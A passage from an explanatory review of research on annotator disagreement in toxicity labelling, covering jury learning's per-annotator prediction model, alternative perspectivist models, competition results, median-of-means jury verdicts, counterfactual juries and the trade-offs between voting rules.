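3. Items with high ambiguity get more context, such as the comment to which someone was replying. Of the remaining items, those with high disagreement go to discussion.
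4. New participants rate each of these items separately, see each other's ranges and talk in groups of two or three. They can't leave until the group has proposed a guideline for similar items.
5. Raters judge the items again with the added context or guidelines. The process can then repeat.

The ranges make it possible to tell an unsure rater from raters who are sure of different things. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, Chen and Zhang start with how far one rater agrees with another. On a scale from 0 to 1,

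agreement of A with B = (length of overlap ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range.

They subtract the width of B's range because wide ranges overlap more by chance. They then add up each rater's agreement with all the others, average the totals and reverse the sign. With two raters, it works like this:

| Rater A accepts | Rater B accepts | Ambiguity | Disagreement | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
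| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Discussion |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.40 | Context |
| 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.27 | Context first, then perhaps discussion |

Chen and Zhang put context before discussion because they expected discussion to fail when people lack the information to judge an item. They acknowledge that the reverse order may sometimes work better, since discussion can reveal what information the group needs.

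To test the method, the researchers had workers rate 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity and 50 pairs of words for similarity. Separate groups of 25 workers rated the items with no help, with context or with guidelines. Another 40 people held the discussions, which produced five guidelines for toxicity and six for word similarity. One of the toxicity guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

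The guidelines lowered the disagreement score by 11.2% on the tenth of comments with the most disagreement, and the reduction for word pairs was 22.2%. But a tenth of 50 comments is only five, and items chosen for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time anyway. The context condition is a partial check on this. Context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, so the guidelines probably caused some of the reduction.

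Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang found some of the guidelines too narrow and others too vague. A guideline that condescending statements are likely to be toxic doesn't help two people who disagree about whether a statement is condescending. In a simulation that gave each item its own remedy, both average scores fell, but not significantly.

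Adding context to every comment reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 3.54%. The increase did not meet Chen and Zhang's threshold for significance. If it is real, some raters may have appeared to agree without context only because they weren't sure what the comment meant.

Guidelines protect raters from social pressure quite well, because raters never meet the people who wrote them. A forceful speaker can influence raters only through the text. But two or three people in a chatroom can end up setting the standard for everyone, and raters may follow that standard without agreeing with it, as with Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines.

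Discussion can even change the categories that annotators use. Annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) at first favoured separate labels for "anti-autistic" and "ableist" language, but kept disagreeing about how to tell them apart. After working together, they proposed keeping only "anti-autistic". Labels from before and after such a change would be answers to different questions, so counting how many people changed their minds would make little sense.

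### Jury learning predicts votes cast alone

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning model learns from ratings that people gave without discussion, so it predicts what each juror would say alone. If the same twelve people met and talked, they might reach a different verdict. Online survey studies of court cases have the same problem, which is why *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) lists the lack of deliberation among its limitations.

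A developer could correct for discussion if it moved everyone by the same amount, for example by adding half a point to every predicted rating. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that it doesn't. The paper analyses two online deliberative polls, in which people answer a survey, discuss the issues and answer it again. The polls had 6,342 and 1,529 participants and covered 32 countries in total. To measure how far deliberation reshuffled opinions, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation:

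τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Leaving ties aside, τ measures how well pairs of people keep their order, so it stays at 1 if everyone moves the same distance. Participants in the deliberation had a lower τ than people who only took the surveys on 97% of opinion questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Knowing where people stood beforehand and how far the average moved is therefore not enough to predict where each person ends up. These were policy opinions rather than toxicity ratings, but a model of deliberating jurors would probably face the same difficulty.

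Training on labels collected after discussion wouldn't solve this. Jury learning lets a developer replace one juror without changing the other eleven predicted votes, which works when jurors vote without discussion. In a real discussion, the new juror might change several of the other votes, and someone who gave one label after talking to one group might give a different label after talking to another.

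The lack of discussion is a problem when jurors need information that other people have. Munir and colleagues cite research in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71%, and argue that only deliberation among local experts could resolve it. A model trained on the original labels would predict the judgements of people who had missed the context. The lack of discussion is also a problem when people haven't formed a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the answers used to train chatbots often don't represent real preferences. A developer who predicts such an answer learns little about what the person would think after considering the question properly.

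For other purposes, votes cast alone are better. Most people read online comments by themselves, so ratings made alone are probably a better guide to how readers will react. Voting alone also protects people who might be talked over. Research on group discussions in the United States has found that people of colour speak less and are less likely to state their own preferences. In jury learning, a Black woman's predicted vote counts in full even if she would have said little in a discussion.

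Independence matters for accuracy too, when there is a right answer. If n jurors' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average vote is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent jurors. With twelve jurors and a correlation of 0.2, that is 3.75. Discussion can still be worth it if it corrects enough mistakes, as it did in Cicero, but a group that copies its most confident member loses much of the benefit of having twelve people.

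Discussion is also much more expensive than collecting separate ratings. Chen and Zhang paid each participant $20 for an hour that included ten discussions, or roughly $4 to $6 per discussion for a group of two or three. At that price, discussing each of the 107,620 comments in Kumar and colleagues' dataset once would cost between $430,000 and $650,000. Collecting five separate ratings per comment, at the rate Kumar and colleagues paid, would cost about $27,000. A platform could use predicted votes for most comments and pay people to discuss only those on which the predicted jury is closely split.

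## How a model predicts each annotator's label

Jury learning needs a vote from every juror on every comment, including comments that nobody has rated. Most annotators in Kumar and colleagues' dataset rated just 20 comments, so the model has to estimate from those 20 ratings how that person would rate a new comment.

Gordon and colleagues compare predicting an annotator's label to recommending films. To predict whether a subscriber will like a film, a service like Netflix can find people with similar taste and check how they rated it. This can work even without information about the plot.

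This method fails for a new comment because nobody has rated it yet, which engineers call the cold start problem. A film service mostly has this problem with new releases, but content moderation has it with every comment because every comment is new. The model therefore has to start from the comment's text and predict a juror's reaction from how that juror and people like them rated similar comments.

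### Text, groups and individuals

The model represents comments and people as lists of numbers called embeddings. During training, the numbers shift until comments that get similar reactions have similar lists, and so do people who react similarly. Each prediction combines three sources of information:

- **The comment.** BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets, turns the text into an embedding. Gordon and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw. Because this embedding depends only on the words, it works for a comment that nobody has rated.
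- **The annotator's groups.** Each category, such as "female" or "conservative", has its own embedding of 32 numbers, which everyone in the category shares. The model learns it from the whole group's ratings, so it helps when one person has given only a few. The traits include gender, race, age, education, politics, parenthood and the importance of religion.
- **The annotator.** Each person also has 32 numbers that nobody else shares. These capture how the person differs from other members of the same groups.

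The model joins these lists end to end and passes them to a Deep & Cross Network (DCN), a design from large recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply features together. If x₀ is the joined list and xₗ is the input to cross layer l, the standard form of the layer computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and training sets the values of W and b.

The multiplication is useful because people differ in more than strictness. Adding a fixed amount to an annotator's predictions works for someone who rates everything one point higher than average, but not for someone who tolerates swearing and objects to jokes about religion. The effect of a joke on the rating then depends on who reads it, which a product of a comment feature and a person feature can represent. The "deep" part of the DCN, a stack of ordinary neural network layers, can learn less regular patterns,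 and a final layer outputs the predicted rating as a single number.

Training minimises the mean squared error. If annotator j gave comment i the rating rᵢⱼ, the model predicted r̂ᵢⱼ, and there are N ratings in total, then

loss = (1/N) Σ (rᵢⱼ − r̂ᵢⱼ)².

The sum runs over individual ratings, so the five ratings of the "little lunatic" tweet count as five examples, each with its own target, and the loss doesn't use a majority label. Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the middle of the scale. If someone seems equally likely to answer 0 or 4, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 2, even if that person would never choose 2.

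Gordon and colleagues train the whole model for two passes through the data, then freeze BERTweet and train the rest for eight more, all on a single graphics card. BERTweet already contains a lot of information about language, and models of its type start to overfit (fit quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones) after a few passes. The DCN and the embeddings for people and groups start from random numbers, so they need more training.

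### How close the predictions came

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments with 24,545 ratings. They compared it with a version without the annotator embedding and with an aggregate model, a fine-tuned BERTweet that makes one prediction per comment for all annotators.

| Model | Information used | MAE (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Text | 0.90 |
| Group | Text and group traits | 0.81 |
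| Jury learning | Text, group traits and the annotator's identity | 0.61 |

For comparison, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that always guessing the average rating gives an MAE of about 1.05 on the same dataset. The test samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a comment's text alone is little help in predicting how a particular person will rate it.

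An error of zero isn't a realistic target, since people sometimes contradict their own earlier ratings.

The improvement was largest for the people whom the aggregate model predicted worst:

| Annotators | MAE, aggregate model | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Male | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Female | 0.86 | 0.60 |

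The aggregate model's error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. With jury learning, the difference was about 5%. Hispanic annotators had the lowest error even though they were the smallest of the four racial groups, with 424 people in the test, so a small group doesn't always get worse predictions. In a separate study, content moderators designed juries that were more diverse than the dataset, and the error for those jurors fell from 1.05 to 0.62.

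It is less clear what the model learned about each person. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a toxicity classifier becomes far more accurate for individuals when its scores are simply shifted up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator. Their comparison doesn't include a model with only this adjustment. Some of the drop in error from 0.81 to 0.61 may therefore come from learning who is strict and who is lenient, which doesn't require a DCN. That would still help predict votes, but a platform would learn less about which comments a given juror objects to.

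### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. For example, Kumar and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters, so if half of the other raters call a comment toxic, about 62% of LGBTQ+ raters will too. A model that predicted the majority label for every LGBTQ+ rater would be wrong about the remaining 38%.

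If a jury were built only from group traits, two people with the same recorded traits would always get the same predicted vote, so it wouldn't matter which of them served. This is why the annotator's identity is an important addition. Group traits reduced the aggregate model's error by 0.09, to 0.81, and identity reduced it by another 0.20, to 0.61. A person's past ratings evidently contain a lot of information that the recorded traits don't.

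Gordon and colleagues also designed the interface to discourage the fallacy. It shows where each juror falls among all annotators in the same group, and it blocks groups too small to fill the repeated draws.

Their test doesn't show how much the group traits contribute once the model has the person's ratings, because they never tested a model with the annotator's identity but not the traits. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with another type of model in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the same toxicity dataset. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, testing one trait at a time.

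The shared group layers produced no significant improvement. As a control, Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled annotators between the groups at random, and the model did about as well as with the real groups. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed labels and false alarms. For female annotators, the average F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones.

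The two studies are consistent if group traits mainly substitute for information about the person, helping when the model has nothing else and becoming redundant once it has about 20 of the person's own ratings. This may not always hold, because Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test combinations of traits, and they expect groups to matter more when the comments attack groups the annotators belong to.

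### Other ways to model annotators

Orlikowski and colleagues started from a model that predates jury learning. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave each annotator a "head", a small layer that predicts that person's yes-or-no label from a shared representation of the text. All the heads share one language model, BERT, which learns from everybody's labels.

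The heads were tested on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They reached an F1 of 63.20 on individual labels. Training 18 separate models, one per annotator, gave 60.94 and took about seven times as long. The heads' majority vote also matched the annotators' majority label better than a standard classifier trained on majority labels, with an F1 of 59.49 against 57.32.

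When the heads disagreed about a post, the human annotators tended to disagree too. Disagreement among the heads predicted human disagreement better than the usual measures of a classifier's uncertainty did.

Heads work best when a few annotators each label many posts. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. A yes-or-no head on BERT's 768 output numbers has 1,538 learned values, compared with 32 for each person in jury learning. On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit posts labelled for emotions, some of the 82 annotators had fewer than 100 labels, and some had never marked a rare emotion. The heads' majority vote beat a standard classifier on only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, the vote beat the classifier on four, although the scores still overlapped a lot between runs.

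Later methods try to use other annotators' labels to help predict each annotator's label, without treating annotators as identical. *Beyond Consensus* calls this partial pooling and finds that the most successful models use it. Jury learning is one way to do this, using the group embeddings and the shared network.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and models each cluster instead of each person. This worked better than majority labels or individual models, and it took fewer resources than training a model per annotator. Grouping people by agreement is probably a safer basis for prediction than grouping them by age. But if a jury used such clusters, jurors from the same cluster would still all cast the same vote, even on comments they would have labelled differently.

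*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) keeps individuals separate. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. Here it takes an annotator's ID and a layer of the language model, and produces two small matrices, A and B. Their product adjusts the layer's weights for that annotator:

adjusted weights = original weights + BA.

The same hypernetwork produces the adjustments for every annotator, so it can apply what it learns from one to another. The demonstration uses only annotator IDs, however, so the hypernetwork has no information about an annotator whose ID is new.

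In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) model groups of values instead of individual annotators. They argue that annotator-specific models generalize poorly to people who weren't in the training data. One version of their method clusters the reasons annotators wrote for their labels, then learns a value embedding for each cluster. The model adds the relevant value embedding to the text embedding before predicting the label. When a label reflects several values, the model averages their embeddings.

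In principle, a jury could then reserve seats for values such as compassion or respect for the law instead of for demographic groups. But to predict someone's label, this version needs their reason for it. A juror who has never seen a comment can't have given a reason, so the platform would have to decide which values each seat stands for.

### Jurors with few or no past labels

A person who has rated nothing has no trained annotator embedding, but jury learning can still use their traits. The group model's MAE of 0.81 is therefore a guide to the error for such a person. It is a rough one because the group model may have trained on other ratings by the people in its test set.

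Xu and colleagues ran a harder test on the same toxicity data. They rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model, ModernBERT, and compared it with other methods on that dataset and four others. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, where only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. They gave all annotators who weren't in the training data the same default embedding, made of random numbers that training had never adjusted.

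For many people in the new test, the model lacked its most useful part, so the poor result doesn't contradict Gordon and colleagues' 0.61. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar annotators would show how much of the poor result this explains.

The winner on toxicity was Xu and colleagues' own model, DEM-MoE, which had the lowest error in every demographic group they checked. It also combines the text, the annotator and the annotator's traits, but passes them to a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks that can specialise in different patterns of judgement. If x is the combined input, a gate calculates a weight pⱼ for each expert fⱼ, and the model uses only the two or three experts with the highest weights:

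p = softmax(Wx + b), and h = Σ pⱼfⱼ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

A final layer turns h into a rating. The gate can send a comment to different experts depending on the annotator. There are as many experts as demographic groups, but training determines what each expert specialises in.

Xu and colleagues credit this structure for the result, and it may well help. Their test also gave an advantage to models that use group traits well, because traits were the main information available about the many new annotators. That would explain why group traits mattered so much in their test and so little in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, which used the same dataset but trained on ratings from every annotator.

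A platform could avoid much of the problem by asking new jurors to rate some comments before they serve. Most people in the toxicity dataset gave only 20 ratings, which cost $1 per person, and that was enough to reduce the average error to 0.61. The developer could then keep the rest of the model fixed and train only the new juror's 32 numbers.

More ratings may not help much after that. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Jury learning wasn't among them, and none used demographic traits. Within a dataset, the algorithms' errors weren't significantly higher for people who had rated fewer texts. Everyone in the tests had at least one rating in the training data, so the result doesn't cover complete newcomers. The tests also didn't measure what would happen if the same person gave more ratings.

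Disagreement with other annotators did predict higher errors. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured it as the share of other annotators who gave a different answer, averaged over the texts a person rated. On the "little lunatic" tweet, for example, the person who chose 0 differed from all four others and would score 1, while each person who chose 3 would score 0.75. When this measure rose by one standard deviation, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared width of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is an increase of 0.4, which is large given that a miss of one whole point produces a squared error of 1.

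This is a problem for jury learning because people often choose a jury to include raters whom the majority would outvote. Some of the disagreement probably comes from careless raters, whose answers no model could predict. But a model that also learns from other people's ratings will tend to shift its predictions for a consistent dissenter towards the majority view. Gordon and colleagues warn about this risk. The small differences in accuracy they found between racial groups don't rule it out, because a group's average can hide individuals whose labels the model predicts badly.

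### Which models do best now

Researchers have compared methods through a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). The 2021 edition had only one subjective task, judging humour. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which used only subjective tasks. That edition scored models on how well they predicted the spread of labels, so a model could do well without predicting who gave which label.

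The 2025 edition added a contest to predict each annotator's own label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results for four datasets. Errors run from 0 for perfect predictions, and the last column shows what a program gets by always giving the most common label:

| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Best system | Its error | Most common label |
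|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sarcasm in conversations | 872 | 37 | Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Spotting irony in nine languages | 506 | 186 | Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Rating whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 500 | twinhter | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 483 | twinhter | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Twinhter, a trained model in the same broad family as jury learning, uses BERT and treats each text-annotator pair as a separate example. It easily beat the other systems when the same four people had labelled every text. The leading systems also used short explanations that those annotators had written for their labels, so the scores are probably better than labels alone would allow. With hundreds of annotators, twinhter did no better than always predicting the most common label.

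Opt-ICL, which won the other two tasks and came first overall, is a fine-tuned large language model whose prompt includes examples of the annotator's past labels. These examples greatly improved its predictions, but demographic details made almost no difference. Demographic details helped some of the smaller trained models more than they helped Opt-ICL. One team found that nationality and ethnicity gave its model the largest gains.

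Of the four datasets, the sarcasm data is most like Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Both have many annotators and a few dozen labels from each, which makes a language model with access to past labels a strong candidate for predicting jurors' labels. However, Lowmanstone and colleagues left such models out of their 2026 comparison because they found in early trials that the models were too expensive and no more accurate than existing methods.

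In Xu and colleagues' comparison, DEM-MoE had the best results on the toxicity data. It also predicted ratings of offensive Reddit comments best for most groups, but a fine-tuned Llama model beat it on ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographic traits were weak predictors of people's answers. Xu and colleagues and the LeWiDi organisers used different datasets, so their results don't show whether DEM-MoE or Opt-ICL would predict a jury better.

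The competition also didn't test predictions for new annotators, which were a major difficulty for jury learning. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test data had already appeared in the training or development data. A platform that seats new jurors therefore can't assume that the winning systems would predict their labels equally well.

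## How predicted votes become a verdict

Once the model has predicted how every annotator would rate a comment, a developer still has to turn thousands of predictions into one decision. A composition such as "six liberals and six conservatives" doesn't identify twelve people. In Gordon and colleagues' test data, 5,388 annotators were liberal and 3,687 were conservative, so someone who picked the twelve by hand could often get the verdict they wanted. Jury learning draws the jurors at random instead, many times over:

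1. A program fills each seat with a random annotator who fits the seat's description.
2. It averages the jurors' predicted ratings to get the jury's score.
3. It repeats this with new draws until it has 100 juries.
4. It takes the median of the 100 scores, which is the middle value when they are in order. If the median is 1 ("slightly toxic") or more, the verdict is "toxic".

Suppose there were only five juries, with scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The median is 1.1, so the verdict is "toxic". Three of the five juries agree with it, and the program reports this 60% alongside the verdict.

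For yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote instead of an average, and the final verdict is the one that most juries reached.

### Which mistakes the median absorbs

Statisticians call this method the median of means. It dates from the 1980s, according to *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020). *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes the textbook version, which splits the data into separate groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme values then distort only the averages of the groups they fall in.

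In jury learning, a wild value comes from a juror whose answer the model predicts badly. Suppose the model predicts 0 for a juror who would answer 4. This lowers the average of a twelve-person jury by 4/12, or about 0.33. If that jury should have scored 0.8, it scores 0.47 instead. The average of the five jury scores then drops from 1.06 to 0.99, which flips the verdict, but the median stays at 1.1.

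The method tolerates only a limited number of these mistakes. *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise* (2023) gives a proof for a regression version of the method, which assumes fewer outliers than half the number of groups. For 100 juries with no members in common, that means at most 49 badly predicted jurors out of 1,200, or about 4%. If the model is badly wrong about 10% of annotators, roughly 72% of twelve-person juries will include at least one of them. The median may still be accurate, because one juror can move a jury's score by at most 0.33 and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

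Gordon and colleagues draw jurors without replacement, but they don't specify whether one person can sit on several of the 100 juries. This matters for small groups such as Hispanic conservative men, of whom the test data included only 54. If a composition reserved one seat on each jury for this group and jurors could sit on more than one jury, each man would serve about twice on average, and any error in predicting his vote could be repeated.

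The median doesn't help when the model errs in the same direction for most jurors, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. If the model underestimates everyone by 0.15, the five scores become 0.65, 0.75, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15. The median falls to 0.95, so the comment stays up.

Newer models make shared mistakes too. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict individual annotators' labels. The models often predicted that everyone would agree about a text that looked straightforward but had divided people. In one example, more than half of the annotators found irony in the reply "How old are you?" to a post reminiscing about old Indian coins. Drawing more juries from predictions like these would only repeat the mistake.

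### What agreement between juries measures

Gordon and colleagues describe the share of agreeing juries as a direct measure of uncertainty. More precisely, it measures how much the verdict depends on which people fill the seats, assuming the jury's composition is right and the model predicts everyone correctly.

The share of juries that reach a verdict can be higher than the share of people who agree with it. In Gordon and colleagues' sample output, 8 of the 12 jurors on the displayed jury vote "toxic", while 85% of juries do. These numbers are compatible. If two thirds of a large pool would vote "toxic", about 82% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries would have a majority for "toxic", and another 11% would tie. With 101 seats, almost every jury would vote "toxic", although a third of the pool would still disagree. A platform could therefore make its verdicts look more certain just by enlarging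 the jury.

Sampling the juries adds a little noise. If 60% of all possible juries would vote "toxic", the share in a sample of 100 juries will typically be off by about five percentage points.

A bigger omission is the uncertainty in each juror's predicted rating, because jury learning predicts only a single rating. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) instead calculates a probability for each answer a person could give. A jury program could draw each juror's rating from such probabilities, and the share of agreeing juries would then reflect some of this uncertainty as well. The share still wouldn't reveal errors in the probabilities.

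The share also doesn't show whether the available annotators are typical of their group. If the dataset's conservatives happen to be unusually strict, every jury drawn from them will be strict on every comment. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) illustrates how much raters' habits can matter. When its analysis accounted for how raters behave across items, the ideal number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings.

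### Counterfactual juries

A user whose comment was removed may want to know how different the jury would have had to be to keep it. Gordon and colleagues answer this with a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in composition that reverses the verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k has now, pₖ* its number of seats on the new jury, and sₖ the group's predicted rating. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", the program solves

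minimise Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

subject to Σ pₖ* = 12, pₖ* ≥ 0, and Σ pₖ*sₖ / 12 > 1.

The seats must also be whole numbers. Take three groups with predicted ratings of 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8:

| Seats (0.6, 1.4, 1.8) | Sum of squared changes | Average | Above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 (current jury) | 0 | 0.93 | No |
| 7, 3, 2 | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| 7, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.03 | Yes |

Moving one seat from the first group to the third flips the verdict. Moving it to the second group doesn't, because the average is then exactly 1 and the formula requires more than 1. Elsewhere, the paper counts a score of 1 or more as toxic. By that standard, either change would flip the verdict, and the counterfactual jury wouldn't be unique. Predicted ratings have many decimal places, so averages of exactly 1 should be rare, but a platform would need to choose one definition before showing users these results.

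Squaring the changes also affects which jury counts as closest. The sum is 2² + 2² = 8 when two seats move from one group to another, but 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 when those seats are split between two other groups, although both changes replace two jurors.

Gordon and colleagues propose using convex optimisation to find a counterfactual jury, a different mix of groups that would have changed the verdict. Standard convex methods can return fractions of a seat, but a program can check every possible mix when the problem is small. Three groups, for example, can share twelve seats in only 91 ways. Sometimes no counterfactual jury exists. If a different verdict required an average rating above 1 and all three groups had predicted ratings below 1, the user would learn that no mix of these groups could have changed the verdict.

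A small counterfactual change shows that the verdict depended on the jury's composition, but it can exaggerate the difference between the two juries. The formula uses one predicted rating per group and leaves out disagreement within groups. The swap flips the official verdict, but if predicted ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1, about 41% of juries with the original composition would score above 1, compared with about 55% after the swap, so either composition could easily produce either verdict.

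### A test on 550 juries

Gordon and colleagues checked the jury's score against real people's ratings. No comment in the dataset had ratings from a full jury of twelve, but some had ten, so they treated each set of ten annotators as a jury. They compared the average of the ten people's real ratings with the average of the model's predictions for them. Over 550 such juries, the mean absolute error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the aggregate model, which makes one prediction for everybody.

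The aggregate model was at a disadvantage because ten people are too few to represent the whole pool reliably. If a comment would average 1.5 across all annotators, but the ten who rated it were strict and gave it an average of 2, a perfect prediction of the pool's average would be off by 0.5. With ten random raters and a standard deviation of 1 in the comment's ratings, that prediction would typically miss their average by about 0.25. A model with information about who the ten are and how strictly they tend to rate can correct for this.

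Averaging reduced the error less than it would have if jurors' errors were unrelated. The model's MAE for individuals was 0.61, and averaging ten independent errors of that size would reduce it to about 0.19. The actual MAE was 0.27, which suggests a correlation of about 0.1 between jurors' errors, though this estimate is rough because the two tests used different sets of ratings. With that correlation, even a very large jury would have an MAE of about 0.2.

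The test is evidence that the model can predict particular juries, but it skips the random draw and the median of 100 juries, because the ten jurors were known in advance. The random draw also removes part of the advantage that the test measured. If a composition mirrors the pool, the median of 100 juries will usually be close to the pool's average, which the aggregate model already tries to predict. Knowing the annotators should help more when the composition differs from the pool. Gordon and colleagues also don't report how often the predicted and real averages fell on the same side of the cutoff. An error of 0.27 wouldn't change the verdict when the real average is 3, but it can easily do so when the average is 1.1.

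Leonardelli and colleagues report that all three leading systems in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition predicted each annotator's label, then combined these predictions to estimate how the group's labels would be spread. Sorensen and Choi's group predictions got worse when they cut the prompt to one example of each person's past ratings. The distance between the predicted and actual spread rose from 0.746 to 0.851 points on the six-point sarcasm scale. On the irony data, however, a system called PromotionGo tied for first place without using any information about the annotators.

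### Average, majority or a single objection

A platform could use the same predictions with a different voting rule. Suppose four of twelve jurors would rate comment A extremely toxic (4), and the other eight see nothing wrong with it (0). Seven jurors would rate comment B slightly toxic (1), and the other five would give it 0. If a rating of 1 or more counts as a vote to remove, four common rules give four different pairs of results:

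| Rule for removal | Comment A | Comment B | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 or more | Removed | Stays | People with strong objections |
| Majority (7 votes) | Stays | Removed | The largest bloc, however mild its views |
| Supermajority (8 votes) | Stays | Stays | The person who posted the comment |
| Any one juror | Removed | Removed | The most easily offended juror |

Averaging gives strong objections more influence because the cutoff is near the bottom of the scale. One rating of 4 balances three ratings of 0, so three jurors can remove a comment that the other nine consider harmless. Jurors can't defend a comment as strongly, because they can't rate it below 0. The effect is probably weaker with predicted ratings, because training pulls the model's uncertain predictions towards the middle.

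The statistician Francis Galton disliked averages for a similar reason. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography, recounts his 1907 argument that a jury setting damages should take the median of its members' figures, because an average gives "cranks" power "in proportion to their crankiness". A majority of jurors would consider any other figure too high or too low. When jurors rate comments, the median rating gives the same result as a majority vote, apart from ties.

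*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) makes an argument like Galton's about panels of language models that score chatbot answers. If a judge produces garbled output, the software may record zeros, which happened up to 33% of the time with the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. *RoPoLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. In one experiment with 30% of the scores corrupted, three small models combined this way beat a single model 18 times their total size. Averaging is still better when errors are random noise. The judges also tended to go wrong on the same items, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53, which limits what any robust rule can do.

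A median limits the influence of an extreme prediction, whether the prediction is wrong or accurately reflects a strong objection. This is a drawback when values are contested. If the four people who object to comment A are the ones it insults, a platform may well want their ratings to count for more.

Majority rule has the best claim to neutrality. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one more vote break a tie. People also defend majority rule with jury theorems. If eleven jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 75% of the time. However, Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that such theorems assume an objectively correct answer. The theorems therefore can't show that seven people who dislike a comment are right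 and five who don't are wrong.

A majority vote favours different groups depending on who is in the pool. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that majority votes typically reflect a Western, white and male perspective. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), the largest groups included white people but also women and Gen Z. The rules that the researchers inferred from majority labels were closer to those groups' judgements.

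A supermajority requirement favours the default outcome. If removing a comment takes eight votes, the comment stays up by default, which favours its author. Requiring eight votes to keep it favours the people it targets instead. A supermajority makes sense if one kind of mistake is clearly worse than the other, as when a criminal court requires more proof than a civil one.

The any-one-juror rule protects small minorities best, but it is also the most sensitive to prediction errors. If the model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting an objection from each juror, and these errors are independent, a twelve-person jury will remove a harmless comment 46% of the time. The error rate rises with larger juries.

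*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests a similar method for groups. A developer starts with a model of the majority's rules for calling a text unsafe and adds the rules particular to underrepresented groups, so that the model takes account of a text that any of these groups flags. This method depends less on any one person's predicted vote. But the added rules can only make the model rate a text as more unsafe. They would help a group when the majority fails to protect it from an insult, but not when the majority wants to delete slurs the group has reclaimed.

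## Who gets the seats on the jury

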